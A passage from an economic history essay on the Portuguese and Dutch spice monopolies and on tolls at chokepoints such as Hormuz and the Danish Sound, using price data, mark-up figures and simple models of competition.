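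The Cape route bypassed every sultan, sharif and customs house between India and Lisbon. It also had room to grow, whereas the number of pack animals and river boats in the Middle East had limited how much the old route could carry (Prakash, *Euro-Asian Encounter in the Early Modern Period*, 2003).

By Lane's figures, the average price of a cargo of pepper in Venice fell from 85 ducats in 1400-25 to 51 in 1475-1500, so Barsbay and his successors had evidently not made it scarce there. This suggests that high charges on the old route did not drive the Portuguese to look for a new one, contrary to the Spice Route pattern. O'Rourke and Williamson reply that Portugal cared more about northern Europe, where it hoped to sell. After 1450, pepper rose in price relative to grain in England, the Low Countries and Austria.

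If pepper was becoming cheaper in Venice and more expensive in Antwerp, then transport between them was costing more, northern demand was growing, or middlemen were making more money. Venice tried to keep the middleman's profit. It barred its own merchants from trading directly in Germany, so German buyers had to cross the Alps and trade in a designated building under government supervision. Venice may therefore have done more than Egypt to make a bypass attractive. But O'Rourke and Williamson assume, but do not show, that the Portuguese were watching northern prices when they planned their voyages.

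### Passes, forts and a fleet

The Cape route alone would have made Portugal one of several spice suppliers, but its king wanted a monopoly. When Pedro Álvares Cabral left Lisbon in March 1500 with the first large trading fleet, his instructions already included steps to block the entrance to the Red Sea.

Under the plan Prakash describes, Asian ships would stay out of the Red Sea and the Persian Gulf. They could trade elsewhere, but not in spices. The Portuguese enforced these rules and taxed other trade through a pass, the cartaz, which every Asian ship had to carry. They seized ships that had none. A captain with a cartaz had to call at a port under Portuguese control and, once it had a customs house, pay duty before sailing on. He could not carry Portugal's enemies or forbidden goods. Similar passes may have existed in Asia earlier, but nobody had used them on such a scale.

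Portugal also needed its own supply of pepper. At Calicut, its agents insisted on loading before the Red Sea merchants. The Portuguese attacked a ship, townspeople looted the Portuguese trading post, and the fleet bombarded Calicut for two days. The Portuguese then moved their buying to Cochin, farther down the coast, where the raja depended on them and was willing to grant a monopoly. But he controlled neither the land where the pepper grew nor the routes to the port, so he could not stop growers from selling to others.

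Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portuguese Asia from 1509 to 1515, set out to control the chokepoints on the spice route. He took Goa, on the west coast of India, in 1510 and made it his main base. In 1511 he captured Malacca, on the strait between the Malay peninsula and Sumatra. Traders from India met traders from China and the Indonesian islands in its port, where they bought and sold much of the clove, nutmeg and mace going west.

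In March 1513 Albuquerque attacked Aden with 20 ships, 1,700 Portuguese and 800 men from the Malabar coast of India. The scaling ladders broke under the soldiers' weight, stranding some of them on top of the wall, and by midday he had called off the assault. In 1515 he retook Hormuz, an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf that he had first taken in 1507 and then lost. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Portugal* describes Hormuz as a Portuguese protectorate from then until 1622.

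Portugal had captured Hormuz, the less important of the two entrances. Meloy cites an estimate by the historian Archibald Lewis that four or five times as much commerce reached the Red Sea as the Persian Gulf in the fifteenth century. A garrison at Aden would have given Portuguese ships water, shelter and supplies near Bab-el-Mandeb, the entrance to the Red Sea. Without it, Portugal had to send a fleet from Goa every season to cruise between Aden and the strait and return to Hormuz in April.

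At first, the blockade seemed to work very well. In 1502 the Mamluk sultan, worried about his revenue, asked the Pope to restrain the Portuguese. In 1504, according to Prakash, the Venetian galleys found no spices at Alexandria or Beirut. But the blockade was not the only possible reason for an empty market. In March 1503 Marco Zorzi, a Venetian merchant, also found no spices in Alexandria, and heard that the sellers were staying in Cairo until the end of Ramadan.

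Venice sent no galleys to Alexandria in 1505, 1506, 1508 or 1509, or from 1513 to 1515, but Arbel gives several other reasons for the crisis. Venice was at war with the Ottoman Empire until 1503, and in 1509 it lost all its mainland Italian territory to a league of European powers. In 1505, Sultan al-Ghuri tried to make the Venetians buy much more of his overpriced pepper. This raised the toll on their trade just as they were losing ground to Portugal, which did not have to pay it. Private Venetian ships still sailed, and the trade never stopped completely.

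### Customs or closure

By the 1510s spices were already getting past the Portuguese barrier. Some of those that passed Hormuz went on through Basra and Baghdad to Aleppo, where they could reach merchants from Venice and Genoa and compete with Portugal's sales in Europe. Spices bound for buyers in Persia or Iraq did not harm those sales. The Portuguese chose to tax the spices going to Aleppo rather than stop them. Prakash cites a calculation by the Danish historian Niels Steensgaard that customs duties at Hormuz averaged 90,000 xerafins a year between 1524 and 1543.

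The customs accounts in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, a collection of translated documents, indicate how steady this income was. The customs house took 95,774 xerafins in 1524 and 85,255 in 1537. In January 1543 it passed from the king of Hormuz to the king of Portugal, and the same collection puts that year's receipts at 108,930. In 1550 it took about 123,000 in less than nine months. The early figures may be too low, because the official who copied them out suspected that Khwaja Maladin had not handed over everything he collected.

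Closing the strait to spices would have put some of this revenue at risk, and the Estado da Índia, the Portuguese government in Asia, was short of money. The Estado received the duties directly, whereas pepper that slipped through to Venice reduced the Crown's sales at Antwerp by an amount nobody could measure exactly. The Portuguese also had reason to keep the Gulf open because they wanted Persia's goodwill against the Ottomans, who conquered Syria in 1516 and Egypt in 1517.

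Portugal soon made exceptions in the Red Sea as well. In 1515 Albuquerque himself granted passes for Aden and Jidda to merchants of the ruler of Calicut, with whom Portugal had made peace. Later governors gave them to other dependent rulers, merchants who lent money to the Estado, and important business partners. One recipient, Khwaja Shams-ud-din Gilani, had explicit permission to carry pepper. Most of the others did not, but Prakash thinks this made little difference, because nearly every ship going to the Red Sea carried pepper.

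Passes could also state a false destination. Old decrees barred Ottoman subjects from trading at Hormuz, but *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman* records that the Portuguese captains there issued them safe-conducts for a place on the Persian coast when they were really going to Basra, which the Ottomans held. In another passage in the collection, an official complains that a viceroy had tried to lease out the customs house for less than 100,000 cruzados a year. The official believed it could yield at least 500,000 if merchants paid export duty.

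Portuguese private traders, many of them employees of the Estado, shipped pepper to the Red Sea. The men supposed to enforce the ban could therefore profit from breaking it, and the government could do very little about them.

Above all, the Estado did not have enough ships and men to patrol the Red Sea every year. It was fairly successful at stopping ships from Malabar, where it had most of its bases. But from the late 1530s, ships from Kanara, farther north on the coast, and from the Bay of Bengal were again bringing Indian pepper to the Red Sea, mostly for Gujarati merchants. The Ottomans also took Aden in 1538. Around 1569 the Portuguese gave up the patrols, which were expensive and intercepted little. The historian Charles Boxer, whose work Prakash summarises, concluded that by the end of the century more pepper reached Jidda from Aceh, in northern Sumatra, than Portugal carried to Lisbon.

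### Steensgaard's custom house

Prakash quotes Steensgaard as saying that "the Portuguese pepper monopoly was not a business but a custom house". Steensgaard called it a redistributive enterprise, meaning it used force to take a share of other people's profits. In his view, the Dutch and English companies of the seventeenth century succeeded instead by managing their stocks and making prices more predictable.

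In 1575 the Portuguese Crown handed the whole Cape trade to a group led by Konrad Rott, an Augsburg merchant. Under the renewed contract of 1580, the group had to buy 30,000 quintals of pepper a year in India, give half of it to the king free of charge, and then buy that half back at 32 cruzados a quintal. This should have earned the king 480,000 cruzados a year without his having to trade, but the contractors never imported the agreed quantities, and Rott went bankrupt when the price of pepper fell.

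Prakash accepts part of Steensgaard's argument but objects to applying it to everything the Portuguese did in Asia, partly because the contrast with the later companies is too sharp. The Dutch company also used passes, violence and monopoly, and it paid growers in the Spice Islands far too little.

The other objection is that pepper became less important. It made up about 95% of the weight of Portugal's Asian cargoes in the first two decades of the sixteenth century, but 65 to 69% in the records from 1587 to 1610. The historian James Boyajian estimated that pepper made up only 10% of the cargoes' value between 1580 and 1640, while cotton and silk textiles made up 62%. By his figures, private merchants owned 93% of the total.

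These figures are hard to reconcile. If pepper was 65% of the weight and 10% of the value, everything else had to be worth about 17 times as much per kilogram. That is possible for silk and gems, but less likely for ordinary cotton cloth. Perhaps the cargo records omitted many private bundles, or Boyajian overestimated them. Prakash acknowledges problems with Boyajian's method but thinks Boyajian was right to give private trade a much larger role.

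The Portuguese also did a great deal of trade within Asia that did not depend on charging anyone for passage. In the 1580s, merchants in Goa sent about 250,000 cruzados' worth of silver and other goods to Macao each year, which they turned into more than 500,000 cruzados of Japanese silver through the trade between China and Japan. "Custom house" is therefore a good description of Hormuz and the king's pepper, but a poor one of what most Portuguese merchants in Asia were doing by 1600.

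### Did pepper get cheaper?

Lane argued that the Cape route did not make spices cheaper for Europeans and at first made them more expensive. He relied mainly on Venetian prices, which end in 1510, but noted that the Portuguese got 66% more for their pepper at Antwerp in 1527 than in 1509.

These prices were not adjusted for inflation, and silver from the Americas was pushing up prices in general. O'Rourke and Williamson therefore measured how much grain a pound of pepper could buy, dividing the price of pepper by the price of grain in the same place. They used records from Spain, England, the Low Countries, central Europe and Florence. Their trends for England imply that the money price of pepper nearly tripled between 1503 and 1582 while grain became about five times as expensive, so pepper lost more than 40% of its value in grain.

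The real price of pepper fell by an average of 0.9% a year after 1503, a rate that compounds to about 60% over a century. The prices of cinnamon, cloves, ginger and other fine spices fell by 1.3% a year, or about 73% over a century. The rates varied from 0.3% a year for pepper in Andalusia to 1.5% in the Netherlands.

O'Rourke and Williamson explain the fall with a simple model. Europe bought at most about a quarter of Asia's spices, so they assume that its purchases did not affect Asian prices. At first, one seller supplies Europe through the Levant, the lands of the eastern Mediterranean. Then the cheaper Cape route opens. If it replaces the old route completely, the new monopolist passes on only part of the saving. If both routes stay open, competition lowers the price further.

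A numerical example can illustrate this, using the demand curve from the earlier toll examples, P = 100 − Q. Buying a load in Asia and delivering it costs Portugal 30 by the Cape and "Venice", which here stands for everyone on the old route, 50 through the Levant. A single seller with costs c earns most by selling (100 − c)/2 loads. With two sellers, each chooses its best quantity given what the other ships, an approach that also goes back to Cournot. If Portugal ships p loads and Venice ships v, Portugal's best quantity is (70 − v)/2 and Venice's is (50 − p)/2. Both conditions hold when Portugal ships 30 loads and Venice ships 10.

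| Who supplies Europe | Loads by the Cape | Loads through the Levant | Price in Europe | Portugal's income after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice alone | 0 | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Portugal alone | 35 | 0 | 65 | 1,225 |
| Both | 30 | 10 | 60 | 900 |
| Both, with a Portuguese toll of 7.5 on Levant loads | 32.5 | 5 | 62.5 | 1,094 |

O'Rourke and Williamson think Europe moved from the first row towards the second in the early sixteenth century, and towards the third as the Levant trade recovered. That would explain why prices kept falling after 1550. It also means Portugal could block the old route entirely without making pepper more expensive than before da Gama's voyage.

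The last row helps explain the conflict at Hormuz. Suppose all the rival pepper passes through the island. A toll of 7.5 a load brings in the most customs revenue, 37.5, so a customs officer wants those five loads to keep coming. The king also sells pepper and, before paying for patrols, would earn 131 more by keeping the loads out. If a full blockade costs over 131 more than collecting the toll, he is better off letting them through and collecting the toll, as his customs officer wants.

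#### What the prices leave open

Europe's population was growing in the sixteenth century, and grain prices tended to rise faster than those of other goods, so a fall in the price of pepper measured in grain partly reflects the rising price of grain. O'Rourke and Williamson checked their results against general consumer prices for England and Belgium and found the same downward trend. This supports their results, but food made up most of what people bought, so the two measures are not very independent.

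Six of the eleven pepper series begin between 1518 and 1555, too late to show what happened when the first large cargoes arrived. A sudden drop after 1503 and a slow decline with some other cause could also produce the same trend line.

O'Rourke and Williamson reject the idea that weaker demand lowered prices, because spice imports grew fast. But the historian C. H. H. Wake, whom they cite, found that Europe's pepper imports rose by only 27% over the century, while imports of fine spices from the Moluccas, the clove islands, grew by 500% between 1500 and 1620. Their argument is therefore much stronger for cloves and nutmeg than for pepper. If pepper really became 60% cheaper, a 27% rise is surprisingly small, since their model assumes that demand was fairly sensitive to price. Perhaps tastes were changing, or people who had to spend more on bread had less left for pepper.

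O'Rourke and Williamson consider properly adjusted prices the true test of whether European traders extracted monopoly profits, but their own model gives reason to doubt this. In their example, the price falls from 75 to 65 with a perfect blockade and to 60 with none. Since the price falls either way, a historian would need to know the costs on each route and the shape of demand to tell the two cases apart. A historian also cannot tell from European prices how much of the profit went to the Crown, to its officials or to merchants in Gujarat.

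Some evidence suggests that the new route brought European markets closer together. The correlation between real pepper prices in the Netherlands and Austria rose from 0.09 before 1503 to 0.63 afterwards. Portugal shipped spices straight to Antwerp, which northern merchants could reach far more easily than Venice. Other changes could have had the same effect, and *Did Vasco da Gama matter for European markets?* (2009), the journal version of the study, calls its ideas on this point "speculations".

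### Hormuz changes hands

By 1600 other Europeans were using the Cape route, which Portugal had found as a way around Egypt and Venice but could not keep to itself. After 1598 the king could no longer find private contractors for his pepper because Dutch and English ships were competing for the trade.

Portugal had let spices through the Gulf partly to keep Persia's friendship, but Persia became an enemy. Shah Abbas regarded Hormuz as Persian, but his army needed ships to take the island. The English East India Company supplied five warships and four smaller vessels in return for access to Persian silk, a share of the plunder, and a share of the customs revenue that had made Hormuz worth holding. The Persians landed on the island in February 1622 while the English bombarded the castle and sank the Portuguese ships there. In April the garrison mutinied and the fortress surrendered.

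The Portuguese moved to Muscat, on the coast of Oman, and opened a trading post in Basra in 1623. According to *Factories, Capitulations and the Dilemmas of Ottoman-Portuguese Detente in Basra*, they kept some presence there until about the 1730s.

For pepper, Portugal failed to meet the first of the six conditions for control. O'Rourke and Williamson cite estimates that in 1515 Malabar grew 48% of Asia's pepper and northern Sumatra 47%, and that only about 30% of Malabar's crop went to Lisbon. Cloves came from far fewer places. Portugal declared a royal monopoly of cloves in 1522 and dominated the Moluccas by 1533, but the historian C. R. de Silva found that the monopoly had little effect on the trade. The Dutch company later went much further in controlling the clove trade there.

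As long as the Red Sea was open, merchants also had a cheap way around Portuguese controls. The Portuguese could inspect a ship's pass, but they could not be sure where its pepper would end up, and some of their own captains falsified the destination. The Estado often preferred collecting revenue from the trade to blocking it. Its officials and allies had their own interests, as Barsbay's officials and allies had at Mecca.

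This only partly fits the Spice Route pattern. Asian merchants smuggled and found other routes, but they were mostly continuing an old trade despite a blockade that was never complete. Portugal did not have to charge much to provoke them, and it lost Hormuz in a war. The only condition that held throughout was that Europeans could not grow pepper themselves. Even so, they did not have to buy it from Lisbon, because Venice still sold it.

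## The Dutch monopoly of nutmeg and cloves, 1602-1800

Nutmeg and cloves, unlike pepper, grew in few enough places for someone to own the supply. In 1600 all the world's nutmeg came from the Banda Islands, a small volcanic group in what is now eastern Indonesia. Cloves grew on somewhat more islands, to the north and west. Portugal had tried to control the spice trade by policing the sea, but the Dutch East India Company (VOC) set out to own the land where the spices grew.

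The company began as a way to end competition among Dutch merchants. In the 1590s merchants in several Dutch cities sent separate fleets to Asia, and one group made a profit of about 400% on the ships it sent in 1598, according to Prakash. But the groups bid against each other in Asia and undercut each other at home, so in March 1602 they merged. According to Vink in *The East Indies*, the Dutch Republic barred all other Dutch ships from sailing to Asia round the Cape of Good Hope and allowed the new company to build forts, keep armies and fleets, make treaties and wage war.

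### Banda, 1609-21

The company tried contracts first. In 1609 Bandanese leaders agreed under pressure to sell only to the Dutch. They were used to selling to whoever paid most, and they kept selling to the English, who offered better prices, and to Malay, Javanese and Makassarese traders. In 1616 the Dutch took the island of Ai by force and made the leaders of the other islands sign again, with no better result. In October 1620 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, the company's governor-general in Asia, wrote to his directors that they would have to subdue Banda and settle it with other people.

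Coen attacked Great Banda, the largest island, in March 1621 with about 1,900 European soldiers and nearly 300 Japanese mercenaries, and occupied it within two days. Many islanders fled to the mountains, where hunger and hardship caused most of the Bandanese deaths, according to the website Atlas of Mutual Heritage. The Dutch deported about 800 people to Batavia (now Jakarta). They also tortured and executed 44 chiefs they suspected of plotting to kill Coen.

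Estimates of the dead range from about 2,500 to 14,000, partly because they count different things. Coen reported about 2,500 deaths from hunger, misery or the sword. The historian Hans Straver thinks that on Great Banda alone, which had 4,500 to 5,000 people, about 2,500 died of famine and disease, up to 100 died in the fighting, and the Dutch enslaved 1,700. The figure of 14,000 comes from subtracting about 1,000 survivors from an estimated 15,000 inhabitants of all the islands, so it includes people who escaped or were enslaved. *Conquest of the Banda Islands by the Vereenigde Oostindische Compagnie (1609–1621)* also puts the loss at about 90% of the indigenous population.

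van Pagee (2024), in *Preface of the Indonesian translation of Banda*, objects to treating the 14,000 as deaths. Descendants of Bandanese families, whose community still lives on the Kei Islands to the south-east, told van Pagee that their ancestors had chosen to leave before the massacre and had taken their history books with them. This is family tradition, and van Pagee does not estimate how many left. But it fits the way historians arrived at the larger number, which shows how many people had gone from Banda and not how many the Dutch had killed.

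The conquest removed the people who had broken the contracts, along with most of those who knew how to grow nutmeg. The company divided the groves into plots and gave them to Dutch planters, who had to sell their whole crop to the company at a price it set. Enslaved people from elsewhere in Asia did the work, and enslaved Bandanese had to teach them how. In 1689, by Vink's figures, Banda had 6,634 inhabitants, of whom 3,619 were enslaved and 1,103 were European. The planters needed about 200 new captives a year to keep the enslaved population at around 4,000.

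### Felling trees and closing ports

Cloves were harder to control, because the trees grew on more islands and several sultans claimed them. The company decided to allow clove trees only on Ambon and a few small islands beside it. In 1652 the sultan of Ternate allowed the Dutch to cut down the clove trees in the rest of his lands in return for a yearly payment. Ambonese villagers had to row the war canoes that carried the felling parties from island to island. People in western Seram, just north of Ambon, fought back until 1656, and the Dutch then removed most of the survivors.

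Most of Ambon's own growers stayed where they were. In 1689, by Vink's figures, Ambon had 58,352 free Asians and 10,761 enslaved people, almost the reverse of Banda's proportions. The company told the villagers how many trees to plant and what it would pay for the cloves.

Smugglers could still sell cloves at Makassar, a port on Sulawesi whose rulers let anyone trade. English, Portuguese and Asian merchants went there to buy them. The company attacked in 1666 with Arung Palakka, a Bugis prince who wanted to free his people from Makassar, which had conquered them. A treaty of November 1667 obliged Makassar to expel the other Europeans. Makassar's ruler soon went back to war, and in 1669 the Dutch and the Bugis took his main fortress.

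The small Banda island of Run was the last English foothold. Its people had accepted King James I as their sovereign in 1616, and with their help an English garrison held out for about four years. After the garrison left, the Dutch killed or enslaved the men and felled every nutmeg tree. England kept its claim to Run until the Treaty of Breda in 1667, which let each side keep what it had taken from the other. An article from the Lowy Institute describes this as swapping Manhattan for Run. Run had no nutmeg trees left to make it profitable, but the English could have replanted them if they had regained the island.

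The company also tried Portugal's method of making Asian ships carry passes. By 1680 it had concluded, in words Vink quotes, that the "true force of the passes was dead", because Asian merchants were sailing under flags of convenience. Disguising a ship's ownership was much easier than hiding a clove tree, which stands in one place for decades.

### Fifteen times the purchase price

*Globalization in the Early Modern Era* (de Zwart, 2016) used company archives to compare the prices the company paid in Asia with those it received in Amsterdam. It found that the gap narrowed for many goods, and that this depended partly on how far the company controlled the market. The price series are in *VOC Prices in the Dutch-Asian Trade, 1608-1800* (de Zwart, 2026).

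De Zwart and Flynn's *The Significance of Early Globalization* summarises trends in the mark-up, the sale price divided by the purchase price, for 16 products that made up over 90% of the company's trade. The mark-up fell for ten products, rose for five and showed no trend for one. It fell fastest for goods from open markets in India and China, and somewhat for pepper, which the company bought under special agreements but never monopolised. For nutmeg it stayed extremely high. The scale on their chart of the nutmeg mark-up runs to 120, compared with 16 for pepper.

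Findlay and O'Rourke's *Commodity Market Integration, 1500–2000* gives clove figures from a different collection of prices. De Vries's *The limits of globalization in the early modern world* (2010) gives prices at both ends of the trade for Bohea, a black tea that any European company could buy in Canton.

| Good | Date | Sale price divided by purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| Cloves, under the monopoly | Around 1640 | 25 |
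| Cloves, under the monopoly | The following century | About 15 |
| Pepper, with several buyers | Most of the 17th and 18th centuries | 3 to 6 |
| Bohea tea, open market | 1715-18 | 8.1 |
| Bohea tea, open market | 1785-89 | 2.0 |

The date of the clove peak is uncertain, because Findlay and O'Rourke put it around 1640 in one passage and in the 1660s in another. The later date makes more sense, since the Dutch were still felling trees in the 1650s.

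For tea, the prices behind the ratios are known. In 1715-18 a Dutch pound of Bohea cost 0.86 guilders in Canton and sold for 6.95 in Amsterdam. The difference of 6.09 guilders had to cover freight, losses at sea and profit. By 1785-89 competition had cut it to 0.33 guilders, with a pound costing 0.33 in Canton and selling for 0.66 in Amsterdam.

For cloves, Rutgers University Libraries' *Prices (Posthumus)* records an Amsterdam price of 5.44 guilders a pound in June 1671. If the company sold cloves for 15 times what it paid in Asia, it would have paid about 0.36 guilders a pound. At the mark-up on pepper, the same cloves would have sold for between 1.09 and 2.18 guilders, so the monopoly would account for more than half of the price. This estimate is weak because it relies on one month's quotation for mixed qualities, and some of the extra money went on soldiers and ships. Still, the clove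 mark-up would have to be overstated by a factor of more than two to match the mark-up on pepper.

De Vries points out that cloves cost less silver in Amsterdam under the monopoly than during most of the sixteenth century, and much less relative to wages or grain. He cites the historian Gerrit Knaap, who argues that the trade in fine spices had never been very competitive. Local rulers and a long chain of merchants had each taken a share, and the company replaced them all. Having one toll-taker instead of several lowers the total charge. Much of the high mark-up must have come from how little the company paid growers. But competition would probably have made cloves cheaper still, since the price of pepper in Amsterdam halved between the 1590s and the 1620s and halved again by the 1670s.

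### What the monopoly cost

The growers' price of 0.36 guilders excludes most of the company's costs of getting cloves at that price. De Vries mentions the many extra expenses of defending and managing the monopoly but doesn't put a figure on them. Staff numbers give a rough idea of their scale. In the late seventeenth century, by Vink's count, the company had 637 employees on Banda, 816 at Ambon, 697 at Ternate and 765 at Makassar. These 2,915 people were about 16% of the 18,000 it employed in Asia in 1700, about half of whom were soldiers.

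Spices, including pepper, then brought in 38% of the sales of the company's Amsterdam branch. If a sixth of the staff was enough to hold the nutmeg and clove islands, the garrisons don't look out of proportion to the trade they protected. But this count leaves out the patrol ships, the yearly payments to the sultan and the wars, and a war could cost more than many years of peace.

The company also held back stock, sometimes enough to supply normal demand for several years, and at times it burned spices it could have sold. The French naturalist Valmont de Bomare reported a large bonfire of them in Amsterdam in June 1760. With the demand curve from the earlier toll examples, P = 100 − Q, a company with 70 loads already in its warehouse would earn 2,100 by selling them all at a price of 30. If it burned 20 loads, it could sell the other 50 at a price of 50 and earn 2,500. It has already paid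 for all 70 loads, so burning 20 leaves it 400 better off. Growing spices only to burn them was still wasteful, which is one reason the company limited the number of trees.

#### Did shareholders get rich?

Shareholders in the Dutch East India Company profited at first. Someone who bought shares in 1602 and held them until 1648 earned an average of 27% a year, according to de Vries. Someone who bought in 1648 or later would probably have done as well with government bonds, and anyone who held shares until the company's end lost heavily.

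The good years therefore came before the company had full control of cloves. De Vries attributes most of the early profit to trade between Asian ports, particularly with Japan, where the company obtained silver that it could spend on goods for Europe. The company always seems to have spent more on protecting and governing its lands than it collected from them in revenue.

Shareholders' returns after 1648 are weaker evidence against the monopoly's profitability than they appear. Investors knew about the spice islands, so share prices already included the profits they expected from the monopoly. Anyone who bought at a price that reflected its full value would earn only an ordinary return, however profitable the monopoly was.

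The company's accounts avoid that problem, though they cover all its trade, not only spices. In Vink's table, sales between 1640 and 1780 came to about 1,994 million guilders and exceeded spending by 219 million, or 11% of sales. Findlay and O'Rourke cite Steensgaard's estimate that the company made a net profit of about 10% in 1740-45. The English East India Company made about 13% in the same years without owning any spice islands.

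None of this evidence shows the profit on cloves or nutmeg alone. That profit was probably large, because the gap between the two prices was wide and the islands were small. But it was not large enough to make the company as a whole much more profitable than its rivals.

### Europe buys cloth and tea

Spices became less important to the company from about 1650. Prakash shows that spices and pepper together fell from 74% of its imports in 1619-21 to 68% in 1648-50 and 23% in 1698-1700. Textiles and raw silk rose from 16% to 55% over the whole period, mostly after 1650, as Europeans took to Indian cotton. Coffee and tea followed in the eighteenth century.

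Vink gives spices and pepper a larger share of Amsterdam sales in 1698-1700, 38%, probably because Prakash values goods at their cost in Asia and Vink at their price in Amsterdam. If so, spices and pepper made up 23% of purchases but 38% of income, and their average mark-up was about twice that on everything else.

Spice sales can rise even as their share of total sales falls, if the total grows enough. The last column of this table is only approximate, because it multiplies the company's sales over ten years by the share of spices at Amsterdam in three of those years. Amounts are in millions of guilders.

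| Decade | Sales | Spending | Share of spices and pepper | Estimated spice sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1640-50 | 78.4 | 42.7 | 59% | 46 |
| 1660-70 | 92.3 | 80.4 | 57% | 53 |
| 1690-1700 | 127.2 | 106.9 | 38% | 48 |
| 1730-40 | 167.0 | 159.0 | 35% | 58 |
| 1770-80 | 199.6 | 186.5 | 35% | 71 |

On this estimate, Europeans spent about as much on the company's spices in the 1690s as in the 1640s, and more by the 1770s. But they spent far more on other Asian goods, which the company had to compete with other buyers for. The company's spending rose faster than its sales, and its overall mark-up fell from 3.97 in the 1640s to 2.37 in the 1760s, by de Vries's figures.

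The company couldn't monopolize cloth as it had nutmeg, because weavers worked across large parts of India and it had no power to stop the Mughal emperor's subjects from selling to the English. Its nutmeg monopoly lasted, but over about fifty years it became a smaller part of the company's business.

### Seedlings on Mauritius

Growing cloves and nutmeg elsewhere took much longer than smuggling silkworm eggs out of Asia. The seeds of both trees soon die if they dry out, so a thief had to keep seeds moist or young plants alive through a long sea voyage. A nutmeg tree is usually either male or female, and a planter can't tell which until it flowers, several years after planting. The Dutch also controlled nearly every place where a thief could find either tree.

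Pierre Poivre, a French traveller and botanist, brought a few nutmeg plants to Mauritius in the 1750s, but they died. He came back in 1767 as the island's chief administrator. He sent ships to islands near Halmahera, where the Dutch had not managed to destroy every tree, and in 1770 they returned with hundreds of nutmeg plants and dozens of clove plants. A second expedition brought more in 1772. Few of the trees survived, but the first cloves ripened in the later 1770s.

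The British moved plants on a larger scale. They occupied Ambon and Banda in 1796, during the wars with revolutionary France, and sent many thousands of seedlings to Penang, off the Malay coast, and to other colonies. Clove trees spread from the French islands to Zanzibar in the early nineteenth century, and within a few decades it was the world's largest producer. Nutmeg reached Grenada in the Caribbean in the 1840s and became so important there that the fruit is on the national flag, as the Lowy Institute mentions.

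The new plantations took about fifty years to noticeably affect prices. Findlay and O'Rourke found that the gap between Asian and European clove prices stayed high until the 1770s, fell steeply at the end of the French wars in 1815, and by the 1820s was one-fourteenth of its level in the 1730s. Taken literally, these figures imply that a mark-up of 15 fell to about 1.1, which would leave almost nothing for freight, so at least one of them must be slightly off. Peace and the end of the old company also helped lower prices, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the new trees.

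Coffee growing spread faster, and this time the Dutch company itself transplanted the crop. In the early eighteenth century Europeans could get coffee beans only from Mocha in Yemen. According to de Vries, the company switched its buying to new plantations on Java between 1722 and 1726, and by the 1730s only a quarter of the coffee Europe received from Asia came from Mocha. Caribbean planters then took Java's market, and by the 1770s Asia supplied less than 10% of Europe's coffee. The Amsterdam price had by then fallen to less than 0.50 guilders a pound, from 1.36 in the 1710s.

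Poivre's expeditions are the best support so far for the Spice Route pattern, since the high price of Dutch spices did much to make them worth the risk. But cloves had been selling at about fifteen times their purchase price for a century before anyone succeeded, and the company had other troubles by the time the trees bore fruit. It lost ships and much of its trade in the 1780-84 war with Britain. In the 1780s it spent 66 million guilders more than it earned from sales, and the Dutch state took over its possessions when the charter lapsed at the end of 1799. Vink writes that French and English activities undermined the spice monopoly after 1770, but a few young trees on Mauritius can't have caused losses of that size.

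### Why it outlasted Portugal's

Portugal kept up a serious blockade of the Red Sea for about thirty years. The Dutch East India Company controlled Banda's nutmeg for 175 years and had nearly complete control of cloves for about 140.

Much of the difference lies in where the plants grew. To control pepper, Portugal would have had to hold two large growing regions, while the Dutch had to hold only a few islands small enough to walk across in a day or so. Skill or ruthlessness was not enough. The Dutch also failed to control pepper, even after they took Portugal's forts on the Malabar coast in 1663, captured the Javanese pepper port of Bantam in 1682 and signed exclusive agreements with rulers in Sumatra.

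Owning the source also made the Dutch monopoly harder to evade. Merchants who avoided Dutch patrols found very few cloves to buy, and after 1669 they could no longer buy them in Makassar, whereas pepper had been available at other ports to anyone who avoided the Portuguese. This control also made inspection easier, because the company could check trees and harvests instead of guessing where a ship's cargo would end up.

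The Dutch company hardly faced the conflict between raising revenue and denying access that had weakened Portugal at Hormuz, because it earned nothing from other traders' nutmeg. It would sell to any customer who paid its price, and only stopped other traders from buying from the growers.

The company's agents were less reliable. Its officials traded on their own account in Asia, as Portuguese captains had, and historians long listed their corruption among the causes of the company's decline. But a planter on Banda had few foreign ships to sell to, the sultan of Ternate received money for keeping his side of the bargain, and Arung Palakka had gained a kingdom from the defeat of Makassar. Each had more to lose by breaking with the company than Portuguese captains had by selling false passes.

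The remaining condition was that buyers could not grow the spice themselves, and the company had no control over this in the long run. It could guard the trees in the Moluccas, but it could not stop people from planting them in Mauritius, Penang or Zanzibar once living plants arrived there.

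## Tolls and closures at straits, 1429-2026

The incense, pepper and clove trades are a biased sample because they are famous partly for the loss of control over them. Suppose 100 rulers held chokepoints, and smugglers or rivals defeated 25 of them. A study of only those 25 would find the Spice Route pattern in every case, although its true rate was one in four. The end of all the old monopolies also proves little, since almost everything from 1600 has ended for one reason or another.

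A fairer test would start with a complete list, such as Gardner and colleagues' count of Rhine tolls, and record how long each toll lasted and why it ended. Two more cases can't replace that count, but they can show where the pattern fails. Denmark taxed ships at the entrance to the Baltic for 428 years. Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, and cared more about whom it could stop than about toll revenue.

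### The king's right to buy

The Sound is a strait between Denmark and what is now southern Sweden, about four kilometres wide at its narrowest. Grain, timber and tar left the Baltic through it, and salt, wine and cloth came in. In 1429 King Eric of Pomerania began charging each foreign ship one noble, an English gold coin. Captains had to stop at Helsingør to pay. The Danes also held the opposite shore, and their guns could sink a ship that sailed past without stopping.

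A flat charge favours large ships with expensive cargoes. In 1567 the Danish Crown switched to a tax of roughly 1 to 2% of the cargo's value, and its income from the toll about tripled. At times in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries the toll supplied up to two-thirds of the state's income.

Officials could not unload every ship to check its cargo, so they let the captain declare the value, and the Crown had the right to buy the cargo at that price. With a 2% toll on a cargo worth 10,000 coins, a captain who declares 6,000 saves 80 coins but loses 4,000 if the Crown buys. Under-declaring therefore pays only if the chance of a purchase is below 80 in 4,000, or one in fifty. This threshold is the same for any false value, because the saving and the loss both grow in proportion to the amount left undeclared. The Crown had to buy only occasionally to keep most captains fairly honest.

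The method had limits. The king needed ready money and someone who knew what the goods would fetch. The "true" value was also open to argument, since rye bound for Amsterdam, for example, was worth less at Helsingør than on arrival.

### Christian IV asks for more

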